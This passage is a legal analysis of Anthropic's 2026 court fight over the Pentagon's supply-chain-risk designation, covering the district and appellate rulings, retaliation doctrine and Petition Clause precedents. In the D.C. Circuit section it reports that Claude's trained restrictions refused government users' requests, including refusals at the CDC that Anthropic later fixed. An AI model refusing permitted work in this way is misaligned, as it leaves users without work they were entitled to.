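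Government lawyers cited another 2026 case, in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin, rejected a retaliation claim by federal employees' unions. Lin thought that case was very different. Its hostile remarks came from talking points that accompanied an executive order, and the order itself had a genuine basis in national security. In Anthropic's case, the orders themselves contained the hostile language.

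Lin's reasoning still leaves the Pentagon a lot of freedom. If Hegseth had let the contract lapse and bought from OpenAI instead, Pickering balancing would have applied. A court would then have given much more weight to the military's interest in a supplier that accepts its terms, and Anthropic might well have lost.

### The claims Anthropic won and lost

Lin also ruled that the government denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. If the Pentagon had asked, the company could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to installed models.

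For this part of the judgment, Lin drew on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The judges held that the Pentagon should have given a company called Hesai notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

Lin held that, under the statute, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth told several congressional committees that no less intrusive measure would work, but did not say which alternatives he had considered. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic.

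Lin also counted it against the government that Michael had dropped his claim about installed models within a week of making it in court. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to order military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, but argued that he could not have meant what he wrote.

Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its argument that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its technology, because the company had cited a few procurement laws in passing and had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. Anthropic also claimed that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. That claim failed against five of them, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the company could not show that they had made final decisions.

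Four bodies won on every claim because nothing showed that they had helped carry out the ban. One was the National Endowment for the Arts, which Lin had used as her example in March. She did not decide some of Anthropic's First Amendment arguments, including one based on the Petition Clause.

### The D.C. Circuit on Claude as a security risk

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion of 25 September, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Lin had concentrated on what officials said about Anthropic, while Katsas paid more attention to how the company builds Claude. Anthropic trains it to follow a written "constitution" of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. According to Katsas, such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

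He also cited the recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. The dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would "perform as needed and intended". The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as the kind of risk the statute covers, whether the Pentagon used it directly or through contractors.

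This argument does not require anyone at Anthropic to be planning sabotage, because a model that refuses an instruction in the middle of an operation can endanger soldiers even if its developer meant well. It is also the best answer to Lin, who stressed that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce its contract terms on military users. Lin is right about the contract, but training can make a model refuse even tasks that the contract allows.

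Katsas's evidence that this had happened is weaker. The refusals that Lin discusses occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In Lin's account, the dispute over the overseas operation was only one executive's remark, which Amodei had cleared up before the sanctions.

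The argument could also apply to almost any AI company, because all the large developers train their models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to forget "all the crazy rhetoric", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. But as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out, other companies' models are opaque too.

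The government justified singling out Anthropic by saying it could not trust the company. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that Anthropic had become more hostile during the talks. The worry about new red lines is commercially reasonable, since a supplier that has refused two uses may later refuse a third. The complaint about hostility is close to what Lin considered retaliation, because Michael's memorandum had described the hostility as coming "through the press".

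The D.C. Circuit also rejected the due process claim. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon act first and notify the supplier afterwards if national security is at stake and the matter is urgent. The majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic asked for reconsideration, and the Pentagon refused in early June, MLex reported.

The matter's urgency is doubtful. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

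### The D.C. Circuit on speech

Katsas set out nearly the same three elements as Lin and agreed with her about two of them. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he accepted that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy and that the company's exclusion was a serious enough harm. But he found "no causal connection between the two".

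He relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay on AI weapons and surveillance. It acted only once Amodei had finally refused the clause on all lawful uses.

Hegseth's post did not change Katsas's mind. He wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive has acted lawfully. He thought "the nub of this dispute was contractual" and that the post, too, was mostly about the contract, since in it Hegseth demanded full access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations.

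The timeline is convincing if the speech in question is Anthropic's support for AI regulation, as Katsas describes it in his introduction, because the Pentagon had known about that support for years. The timeline is less convincing against Lin's theory that officials were angry about the company's public criticism during the talks, because most of that criticism came in the seven weeks before the sanctions. In the extract, Katsas discusses Hegseth's post but not Michael's complaints about the press, which were Lin's best evidence.

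Katsas also had less to explain than Lin. He only had to decide why the Pentagon had excluded Claude from its own supply chain, and a failed negotiation is a good reason for a customer to do that. Lin also had to explain the ban at civilian agencies such as the Treasury.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the two-to-one decision because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action. According to Reason, she therefore did not reach the First Amendment question. Her vote does not support Lin's finding of retaliation.

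The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic *did* fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That is probably a mistake, since it would have been a reason to agree with the majority. It also doesn't fit her remarks at the hearing in May, when she strongly criticised Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government.

### The two courts side by side

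| | Lin, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The § 3252 designation, both posts, and what other agencies did in response | The § 4713 designation |
| Anthropic's speech | Its criticism of the Pentagon's position during the talks | Its advocacy of AI safety and regulation |
| Why officials acted | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
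| Hegseth's post | Direct evidence of his motive | Mostly a complaint about the contract |
| Trust | Public criticism does not make a supplier a likely saboteur | Claude's restrictions gave the Pentagon good reason for doubt |
| Notice | The Pentagon should have warned Anthropic first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| National security | Judges should defer, but must check that the stated reason is genuine | Weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's job |

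Both courts accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that national security concerns do not "warrant abdication of the judicial role". The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the secretary's responsibility for assessing the risks of a new technology.

Courts have good reason to defer to the Pentagon about the technology, because it knows better than any judge how much unpredictability it can tolerate in a military system. But it has no special expertise about why its own officials acted, and courts regularly decide questions of motive.

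The two are hard to separate in practice. A secretary who distrusts a supplier because of what it tells newspapers can call his distrust a security judgement, and a court that defers to that judgement will also excuse the motive. Lin raised this danger at the July hearing when she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

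If courts never deferred to the government, they would create the opposite problem, because a company could protect an unpopular contract position by publicising it and then calling any adverse decision retaliation. The government would have to prove that it had not been influenced by speech it could hardly have ignored. Lin addressed this problem by leaving the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

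### Critics and defenders of the rulings

The day after Lin issued her judgment, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, criticised it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

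This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon replace Claude, which Lin's judgment allows, but it does not justify Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's order to contractors about their private business.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports Lin's reading of § 3252. Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Pentagon's classified networks. The article describes the statute's verbs, such as "sabotage" and "subvert", as the language of espionage. It also argues that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

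The D.C. Circuit's ruling also has defenders. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) argues mainly that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic did not dispute that. The designation goes further than an ordinary cancellation because it also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. That may be a sensible precaution if Claude is unreliable, because the military could otherwise end up depending on it through another company's software.

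Most of the outsiders who filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic. They included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

One supporting brief, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, argued that § 4713 defines risk in technical terms and that the wider Act puts reducing a risk ahead of banning a supplier. On this view, Congress wanted the Pentagon to apply concrete standards before excluding a supplier, and a general loss of trust would not be enough.

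After the ruling, Kevin Frazier made a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026). He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, even though records of Congress's discussions show that it had different threats in mind. He acknowledges that such records do not settle what a statute means. The wording "any person" is still an obstacle to his argument, because Congress could have written "an adversary", as it had in § 3252.

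The technology industry worried about the consequences for other suppliers. On the day of the ruling, Jones (2026) published the reaction of the trade association CCIA in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*. A week later, CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

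CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is reasonable. Software companies often limit what customers may do with their products. After this ruling, a company that insists on such limits in a Pentagon contract can't be sure whether it risks losing just that sale or all its military business.

### What remains in force

By December 2026 Anthropic had defeated most of the sanctions but not the one that matters most for its work with the military.

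| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful and granted a permanent injunction against agencies that had carried it out |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Lin cancelled it |
| Designation under § 3252 | Lin cancelled it |
| Designation under § 4713 | In force |

Civilian agencies may use Claude again but are not required to. Companies that work for the Pentagon may use it in their other business, but not in their Pentagon work.

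On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not responded by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings for the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to overrule a panel, but not how often it declines to rehear a case. If it rehears this one, it could adopt Henderson's view of the statute and never decide whether the Pentagon retaliated.

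The position in the Ninth Circuit is less clear. The government appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend it. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the preliminary injunction, so the government would normally have to appeal against that judgment, and it is unclear whether the government has done so. Lin refused to delay the permanent injunction even for seven days, noting that the government had obeyed the preliminary injunction for five months without showing that this caused any harm.

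## Is lobbying for a safety law protected from retaliation?

Neither 2026 ruling was based on Anthropic's lobbying. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company because officials had punished its public criticism of the Pentagon. She wrote in a footnote that she had not decided the company's claim of retaliation under the Petition Clause, which covers lobbying. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had not excluded Anthropic for supporting AI regulation.

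Under older cases, the government generally may not punish a company for asking legislators to pass a law, even if the company sells to the government and hopes the law will hurt its rivals. But the company has to prove that officials acted because of its lobbying, which is much harder than showing that the lobbying is protected.

### What Anthropic's lawyers argued

When Anthropic sued in March 2026, its lawyers presented its advocacy, including its lobbying, as speech. They named three federal bills it had backed, including the CREATE AI Act of 2025, and cited its support for SB 53 and Amodei's essay against the moratorium. They also mentioned its "bipartisan lobbying effort" and its gifts to groups that promote AI safety.

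They instead argued that Anthropic had petitioned the government, within the meaning of the Petition Clause, when it explained its usage restrictions to the Pentagon and tried to persuade officials to accept them. They said the government retaliated because the company refused to change its position on the uses of Claude and publicly explained its refusal. They did not allege that officials were angry about SB 53 or the gifts.

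Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, takes the same approach. It lists "supporting or opposing state and federal legislation" among the company's protected activities, but its one paragraph on the Petition Clause covers only Anthropic's attempts to persuade Hegseth. Its evidence of motive is Hegseth's post, Michael's complaints about the press and the severity of the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyers relied on Hegseth's language again in October, quoting his attacks on its "defective altruism" and "ideology".

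The government mainly argued that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue", because the dispute was about a contract. Its lawyers added that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. Lin quotes no separate reply from the government to the petition theory.

Anthropic's lawyers probably had good reason not to emphasize the lobbying. Their best documents were about the contract and the press, and the government's point about timing would have been stronger against a claim based on lobbying.

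The petition theory could still matter if a higher court reverses Lin's ruling on speech. If a private request to keep the restrictions counts as a petition, Anthropic would have engaged in protected activity even if it had refused the contract terms quietly. Government lawyers could reply that the government objected to the refusal, not the request. They could also warn that almost every supplier asks an agency for better terms at some point, so any of them could call a lost contract retaliation.

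### Lobbying for selfish reasons

Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety laws to hurt its competitors. Even if he was right, the lobbying was probably protected, because the Supreme Court held in two antitrust cases that companies may seek laws for selfish reasons.

In *Noerr* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and legislators against trucking. The firm made much of its material look like the work of independent citizens. The campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The Court held that the campaign did not break antitrust law, reasoning that people have a right to tell their representatives which laws they want, whatever their motives.

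*Pennington* (1965) is closer to the charge against Anthropic. A small coal company accused the miners' union and several large coal companies of persuading the Labor Department to set a high minimum wage for firms that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The small company said the aim was to drive firms like it out of the market. The Court held that lobbying for the rule was lawful even if that was the aim.

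Neither case involved an official punishing a lobbyist. Both interpret the antitrust laws, which the Court read narrowly in *Noerr* partly to avoid a conflict with the right to petition. Still, if a general ban on anticompetitive schemes does not cover selfish lobbying, an agency would struggle to argue that it may punish a company for lobbying selfishly. Concern about regulatory capture doesn't justify canceling a company's contracts because it supported a bill, though it may be a good reason to vote against the bill.

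The main exception is for a "sham", in which a company uses the petitioning process to harm a rival and does not care about the outcome. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), trucking companies allegedly opposed their competitors' licence applications regardless of merit, to keep them tied up in hearings. In *Omni* (1991), the Court refused to apply the exception to a dominant billboard company that had lobbied a city to restrict new billboards, because the company wanted the restrictions. Anthropic plainly wanted California to pass SB 53, so the exception would not apply to it even if its motives were bad.

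Companies also lose this protection when they make private arrangements instead of asking the government to act. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down competing plastic conduit. Many governments copied the association's code into law, but the Court held that *Noerr* did not protect the scheme. Similarly, AI developers that want to slow progress may jointly ask Congress to limit how capable models can become, but *Noerr* would not cover a private agreement between them like the one OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

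### Lobbyists who sell to the government

Government contracts complicate the question, because an agency can usually stop buying from a company without giving a reason. The plaintiff in *Umbehr* (1996) hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that he could sue if they ended it because of his criticism, though a court would have to apply *Pickering* balancing. It did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same right.

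The Court decided *O'Hare* on the same day. The owner of a towing company said an Illinois city had removed his firm from the list of companies it called in rotation after he refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The Court held that he could sue. So the government generally can't lawfully drop a supplier for its criticism or for its political support of someone else.

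An organisation can also sue for retaliation over the loss of a benefit it had no right to. The Arizona Students' Association campaigned for a ballot measure to fund education, and the state's university regents then stopped collecting the student fee that paid for the group. They later let students opt in but made the group cover the cost of collection. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents bind Lin, ruled that the group could sue, even though the regents had never been obliged to collect the fee. Lin took her three elements of retaliation from this case. It is a useful precedent for a company that loses money after campaigning for a law, but the judges decided only that the students' allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. They did not rule on whether the regents had retaliated.

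*Hartman v. Moore* (2006) has the most similar facts. William Moore ran a company that made machines for reading addresses on mail. He lobbied Congress to make the Postal Service buy his kind of machine, although postal officials preferred another. Postal inspectors then investigated him, and prosecutors charged him with crimes. A judge acquitted him for lack of evidence, and Moore sued the inspectors, alleging that they had pushed for the prosecution because he had lobbied.

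Nobody seriously doubted that the Constitution protected Moore's lobbying. The Supreme Court focused on causation, because the inspectors he accused had not made the decision to charge him. It ruled that he also had to prove there was no probable cause for the charges. That requirement applies to prosecutions, not to cancelled contracts, but the case shows how a claim can be held up by questions about the government's reasons even when nobody disputes the lobbying.

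### Whether the Petition Clause adds anything

A company that lobbies for a public safety law probably gets about the same protection from the Petition Clause as from the Speech Clause. In its complaint, Anthropic cited a 2025 ruling that the two kinds of retaliation claim have identical elements. Its lawyers also cited *McDonald v. Smith* (1985) to show that the two rights are closely related, but that case weighs against giving petitions extra protection. McDonald had written to Ronald Reagan attacking a candidate for federal prosecutor, who sued him for libel. The Court held that a petition gets no more protection from a libel suit than other speech does.

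*Guarnieri* (2011) points toward the same conclusion. A Pennsylvania police chief won back his job through a union grievance and then claimed that the town had punished him for filing it. The Court held that a public employee who sues under the Petition Clause must have petitioned about a matter of public concern, as in a speech case. It worried that courts would otherwise supervise ordinary workplace disputes. But it warned judges not to assume that the Speech and Petition Clauses are always equivalent.

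A company that lobbied for an AI safety law would easily pass the public-concern test, because catastrophic risk is an obvious subject of public debate. Private lobbying would also qualify. In *Givhan* (1979), the Court protected a teacher who had complained privately to her principal about racial discrimination. Anthropic's confidential draft bill would therefore probably have as much protection as its public endorsement of SB 53. Its talks with the Pentagon are a harder case, because they concerned the terms for selling its own product, but Lin thought the subject was still of public concern.

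### Pressure through other companies

Officials can also hurt a lobbyist indirectly, by pressuring the businesses it depends on. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. In *Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment.

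The same principle would apply to an official who told cloud companies that regulators would treat them better if they dropped a developer that supported a state AI bill. Hegseth's order to military contractors pressured Anthropic's business partners much more openly. An official who only told a developer's partners that the bill was foolish would be within the law.

### Election spending

The First Amendment also covers most corporate spending on politics. In *Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court let companies spend money to influence ballot measures, and *Citizens United* extended the principle to candidate elections. A company that lost a government contract because of a lawful gift to a group like Public First Action would therefore have much the same claim as one that lost it over an endorsement, and *O'Hare* would support that claim.

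Government suppliers have less freedom to make political donations. Federal law bars them from contributing to candidates, parties or political committees in federal elections, from the start of contract negotiations until the work ends. In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), the full D.C. Circuit upheld the ban as it applied to individual contractors, because it helps prevent officials from trading contracts for donations. The ban may be one reason Anthropic gave to a nonprofit and barred it from using the money to influence candidate elections. If an agency punished a supplier for an unlawful contribution, the supplier would have a much weaker retaliation claim.

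### What officials may still do

Officials may legally attack a company's motives and argue against its bills, as Sacks did. They may also ignore its lobbying, because the Supreme Court held in *Knight* (1984) that the right to petition does not oblige policymakers to listen or respond.

Congress can also lawfully block a company's proposals, even out of spite. Courts rarely strike down an otherwise valid law because legislators had a bad motive for passing it, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). If Congress overrode every state AI law partly to spite Anthropic, the company would have little chance of winning a retaliation claim, because the law would treat all developers alike.

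Agencies may choose other suppliers on the merits. Anthropic accepted this in its brief, writing that the First Amendment does not let a company force the government to award it a contract or accept its preferred terms. An agency may prefer a model that is cheaper, more reliable or less restricted, even if the company that loses the contract is a prominent lobbyist.

But an agency probably could not require a supplier to stop lobbying. Congress once required groups that received money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A clause barring an AI supplier from supporting state safety laws would try to impose that kind of control.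 The company would hardly need to prove a motive, because the contract would state the restriction.

### Refusing a contract term

Anthropic's refusal to drop its usage restrictions is harder to defend as speech than an endorsement of a bill, because the restrictions concern the product the Pentagon was buying. Declining to sell something on a customer's terms is mainly a business decision, even if the reasons are moral.

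The strongest precedent for treating the refusal as conduct is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Several law schools had kept military recruiters off campus to protest the ban on openly gay soldiers, and the Court upheld a law that threatened their universities' funding. It reasoned that excluding recruiters was not inherently expressive, because an observer who saw them interviewing elsewhere would not know that the school was making a point unless the school explained it. Similarly, an outsider who learned only that Anthropic had rejected a contract could not tell whether it objected to mass surveillance or wanted more money.

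Anthropic's lawyers gave two main answers in their D.C. Circuit brief. Relying on *Janus*, the union case that Lin also cited, they argued that negotiating positions are speech when they concern important public questions. They also argued that even if the refusal was conduct, Anthropic meant it to express its principles on AI safety, and Hegseth understood it that way, since he complained about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". That complaint is weak evidence of how he understood the refusal, because he could have been talking about Amodei's statements instead.

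The lawyers also pointed out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. They said the judges did not need to decide whether every supplier's negotiations are protected, because Anthropic's plainly were. That would keep the rule narrow, but a supplier with an ethical mission statement would get better protection than a supplier without one, even if both refused the same clause, and other suppliers could rewrite their charters to get that protection.

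Another theory is that the government was trying to compel expression. In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) argue that Anthropic's design choices for its models are protected expression. On this view, Anthropic decides what Claude will and will not do much as an editor decides what to print, and the government may not punish it for refusing to change those decisions.

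How Anthropic builds Claude gives this some support. The D.C. Circuit quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, saying that training makes the model follow "a set of normative principles", such as respect for privacy and political freedom. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether the same would be true if a company left those choices to an AI system. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

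The theory fits the Pentagon dispute poorly in one respect, because the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop two contract terms, and a customer can use a product for surveillance without making its supplier say anything. The theory would be stronger if officials had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude. The theory also carries a risk for Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit cited the company's value-based training of Claude as a reason to doubt that the model would do what the military needed. Describing Claude persuasively as an expression of Anthropic's values therefore makes it easier for the Pentagon to argue that it wants a different model.

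Endorsing a state bill raises none of these difficulties, because an endorsement is speech in the ordinary sense and doesn't change the product the agency is buying. If the government had openly barred Anthropic for supporting SB 53, the company would have found it easier to prove that its activity was protected.

### A cancelled contract

Suppose a federal health agency pays an AI company $10 million a year for software that sorts medical records. On 1 March the company endorses a California bill that would require safety tests for AI models. On 1 April the agency cancels the contract "for convenience", under a standard clause that lets the government end a contract without accusing the supplier of anything.

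The endorsement is clearly protected activity, even though the company might gain from the law and was addressing California rather than the federal agency that did the cancelling.

The loss is also serious enough to count as retaliation. The test is whether it would discourage an ordinary company from speaking, and losing $10 million a year easily would. The company can meet this test even if it keeps lobbying, since otherwise officials could escape responsibility by targeting someone who won't be deterred. Anthropic's second gift to Public First Action, made five months after the government barred Anthropic, would therefore not have defeated a retaliation claim by Anthropic.

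Next, the company must show that the endorsement was a substantial reason for the cancellation. Someone who made or influenced the decision must at least have known about the endorsement. In *Umbehr*, the Court said a contractor must prove more than the fact that he criticised officials before they ended his contract.

Even if the company proves that its lobbying was a motive for the cancellation, the agency can still win by proving that it would have cancelled anyway. This rule comes from *Mt. Healthy* (1977), in which a school board refused to rehire a teacher who had called a radio station about a dress code but had also made obscene gestures at students. The Court did not want the call to make his job safer. Without the rule, a struggling supplier could protect its contract by endorsing a bill shortly before renewal.

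Pickering balancing would probably favour the company, because its opinion of a California bill has no effect on how well its software sorts records. The result might be different if the agency had hired the company to advise it on overriding state AI laws, because an agency can reasonably want its policy advisers to support its policy.

Most of the uncertainty is therefore about motive. The table changes the evidence, the delay and the agency's explanation.

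| Evidence of motive | Delay | Agency's explanation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding official emails, "They backed that bill, so cut them off" | One month | None | Company wins |
| The same email | One month | Auditors had already recommended cancelling because of dangerous errors | Agency wins if it proves it would have followed the advice |
| No direct evidence | One month | Budget cuts, but it hires a more expensive replacement | Company has a good chance |
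| No direct evidence | One month | A cheaper supplier, chosen in January | Agency wins |
| No direct evidence | 20 months | A cheaper supplier | Agency wins |
| The official called the bill "a disaster" in a speech | One month | The company refused a new contract term in March | Uncertain, but the agency has the advantage |

A long delay between the lobbying and the alleged retaliation weakens a claim, but courts have no fixed limit. In *Breeden* (2001), an employment discrimination case, the Supreme Court said that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection at all. The Ninth Circuit has said that a gap of three to eight months can support an inference of retaliation, depending on the circumstances. The order of events may matter more than the length of the gap. Under *Breeden*, an employer may go ahead with a plan it was already considering, so an agency that chose its new supplier in January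 should win.

If there is no incriminating email, a false explanation can serve as evidence instead. If the agency blames its budget and then spends more, a judge may infer that it is hiding the real reason. The company could also compare itself with other suppliers. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), a Texas councilwoman who had organised a petition against the city manager was arrested for taking a government document, the petition itself. She reviewed a decade of local cases and found no one charged in similar circumstances. The Court ruled that judges should consider such evidence. Records showing that the health agency had never before cancelled a contract over a similar budget cut would similarly help the AI company.

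The last row resembles Anthropic's position in February 2026. The official dislikes the company's politics, but the company has also just refused something the agency wants. The speech proves only that the official opposed the bill, which he was entitled to do, and the refusal gives the agency a lawful reason to switch. The company would have a much better chance if the agency did more than switch, for example by telling other agencies not to buy from it.

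Even if the company won, it might not recover much money. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue federal officers personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A judge could order the agency to reverse the cancellation or decide again without considering the endorsement, but the contract might expire first. The government could also argue that the dispute is really about a contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The Supreme Court accepted that kind of argument in two 2025 emergency orders about cancelled research and teacher-training grants. A company would do best to challenge the punishment itself rather than ask for payment under the contract.

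### Why motive is harder to prove than protection

A company can use a public letter or a disclosure form to prove that it lobbied. To prove why officials acted, it needs evidence of what they wrote and said to each other, most of which the officials hold.

Frequent lobbying also makes timing weaker evidence of retaliation. Anthropic was so active in the months before the sanctions that almost any decision against it would have come soon after some lobbying. And if officials keep working with a company through years of advocacy, as the Pentagon did, they can cite that history as proof that they didn't mind. A company that speaks up once and loses its contract the next week has better evidence than one that has campaigned for years.

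Hostile remarks can be ambiguous too. In its complaint, Anthropic quoted Trump as saying that he had fired the company "like dogs, because they shouldn't have done that". "That" could refer to the contract terms, Amodei's public statements, the company's politics or all of them. Before the sanctions, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department would make sure Anthropic paid a price "for forcing our hand like this". The remark sounds vindictive, but it fits the contract dispute better than it fits SB 53.

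How much evidence a company can gather depends partly on the court. Lin considered sworn statements from outside the government's official record, noting that courts in her circuit typically allow both sides to gather evidence for constitutional claims that differ from their other claims. A supplier excluded under § 4713 has less chance to gather evidence, and officials who use that statute are less likely to have to explain their emails, because the case goes to the D.C. Circuit, which does not hold trials or question witnesses.

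On the public evidence, Anthropic would probably lose a claim that the government barred it because of its lobbying for safety laws. The company could easily prove the lobbying and the harm, but no known message from an official connects the two.
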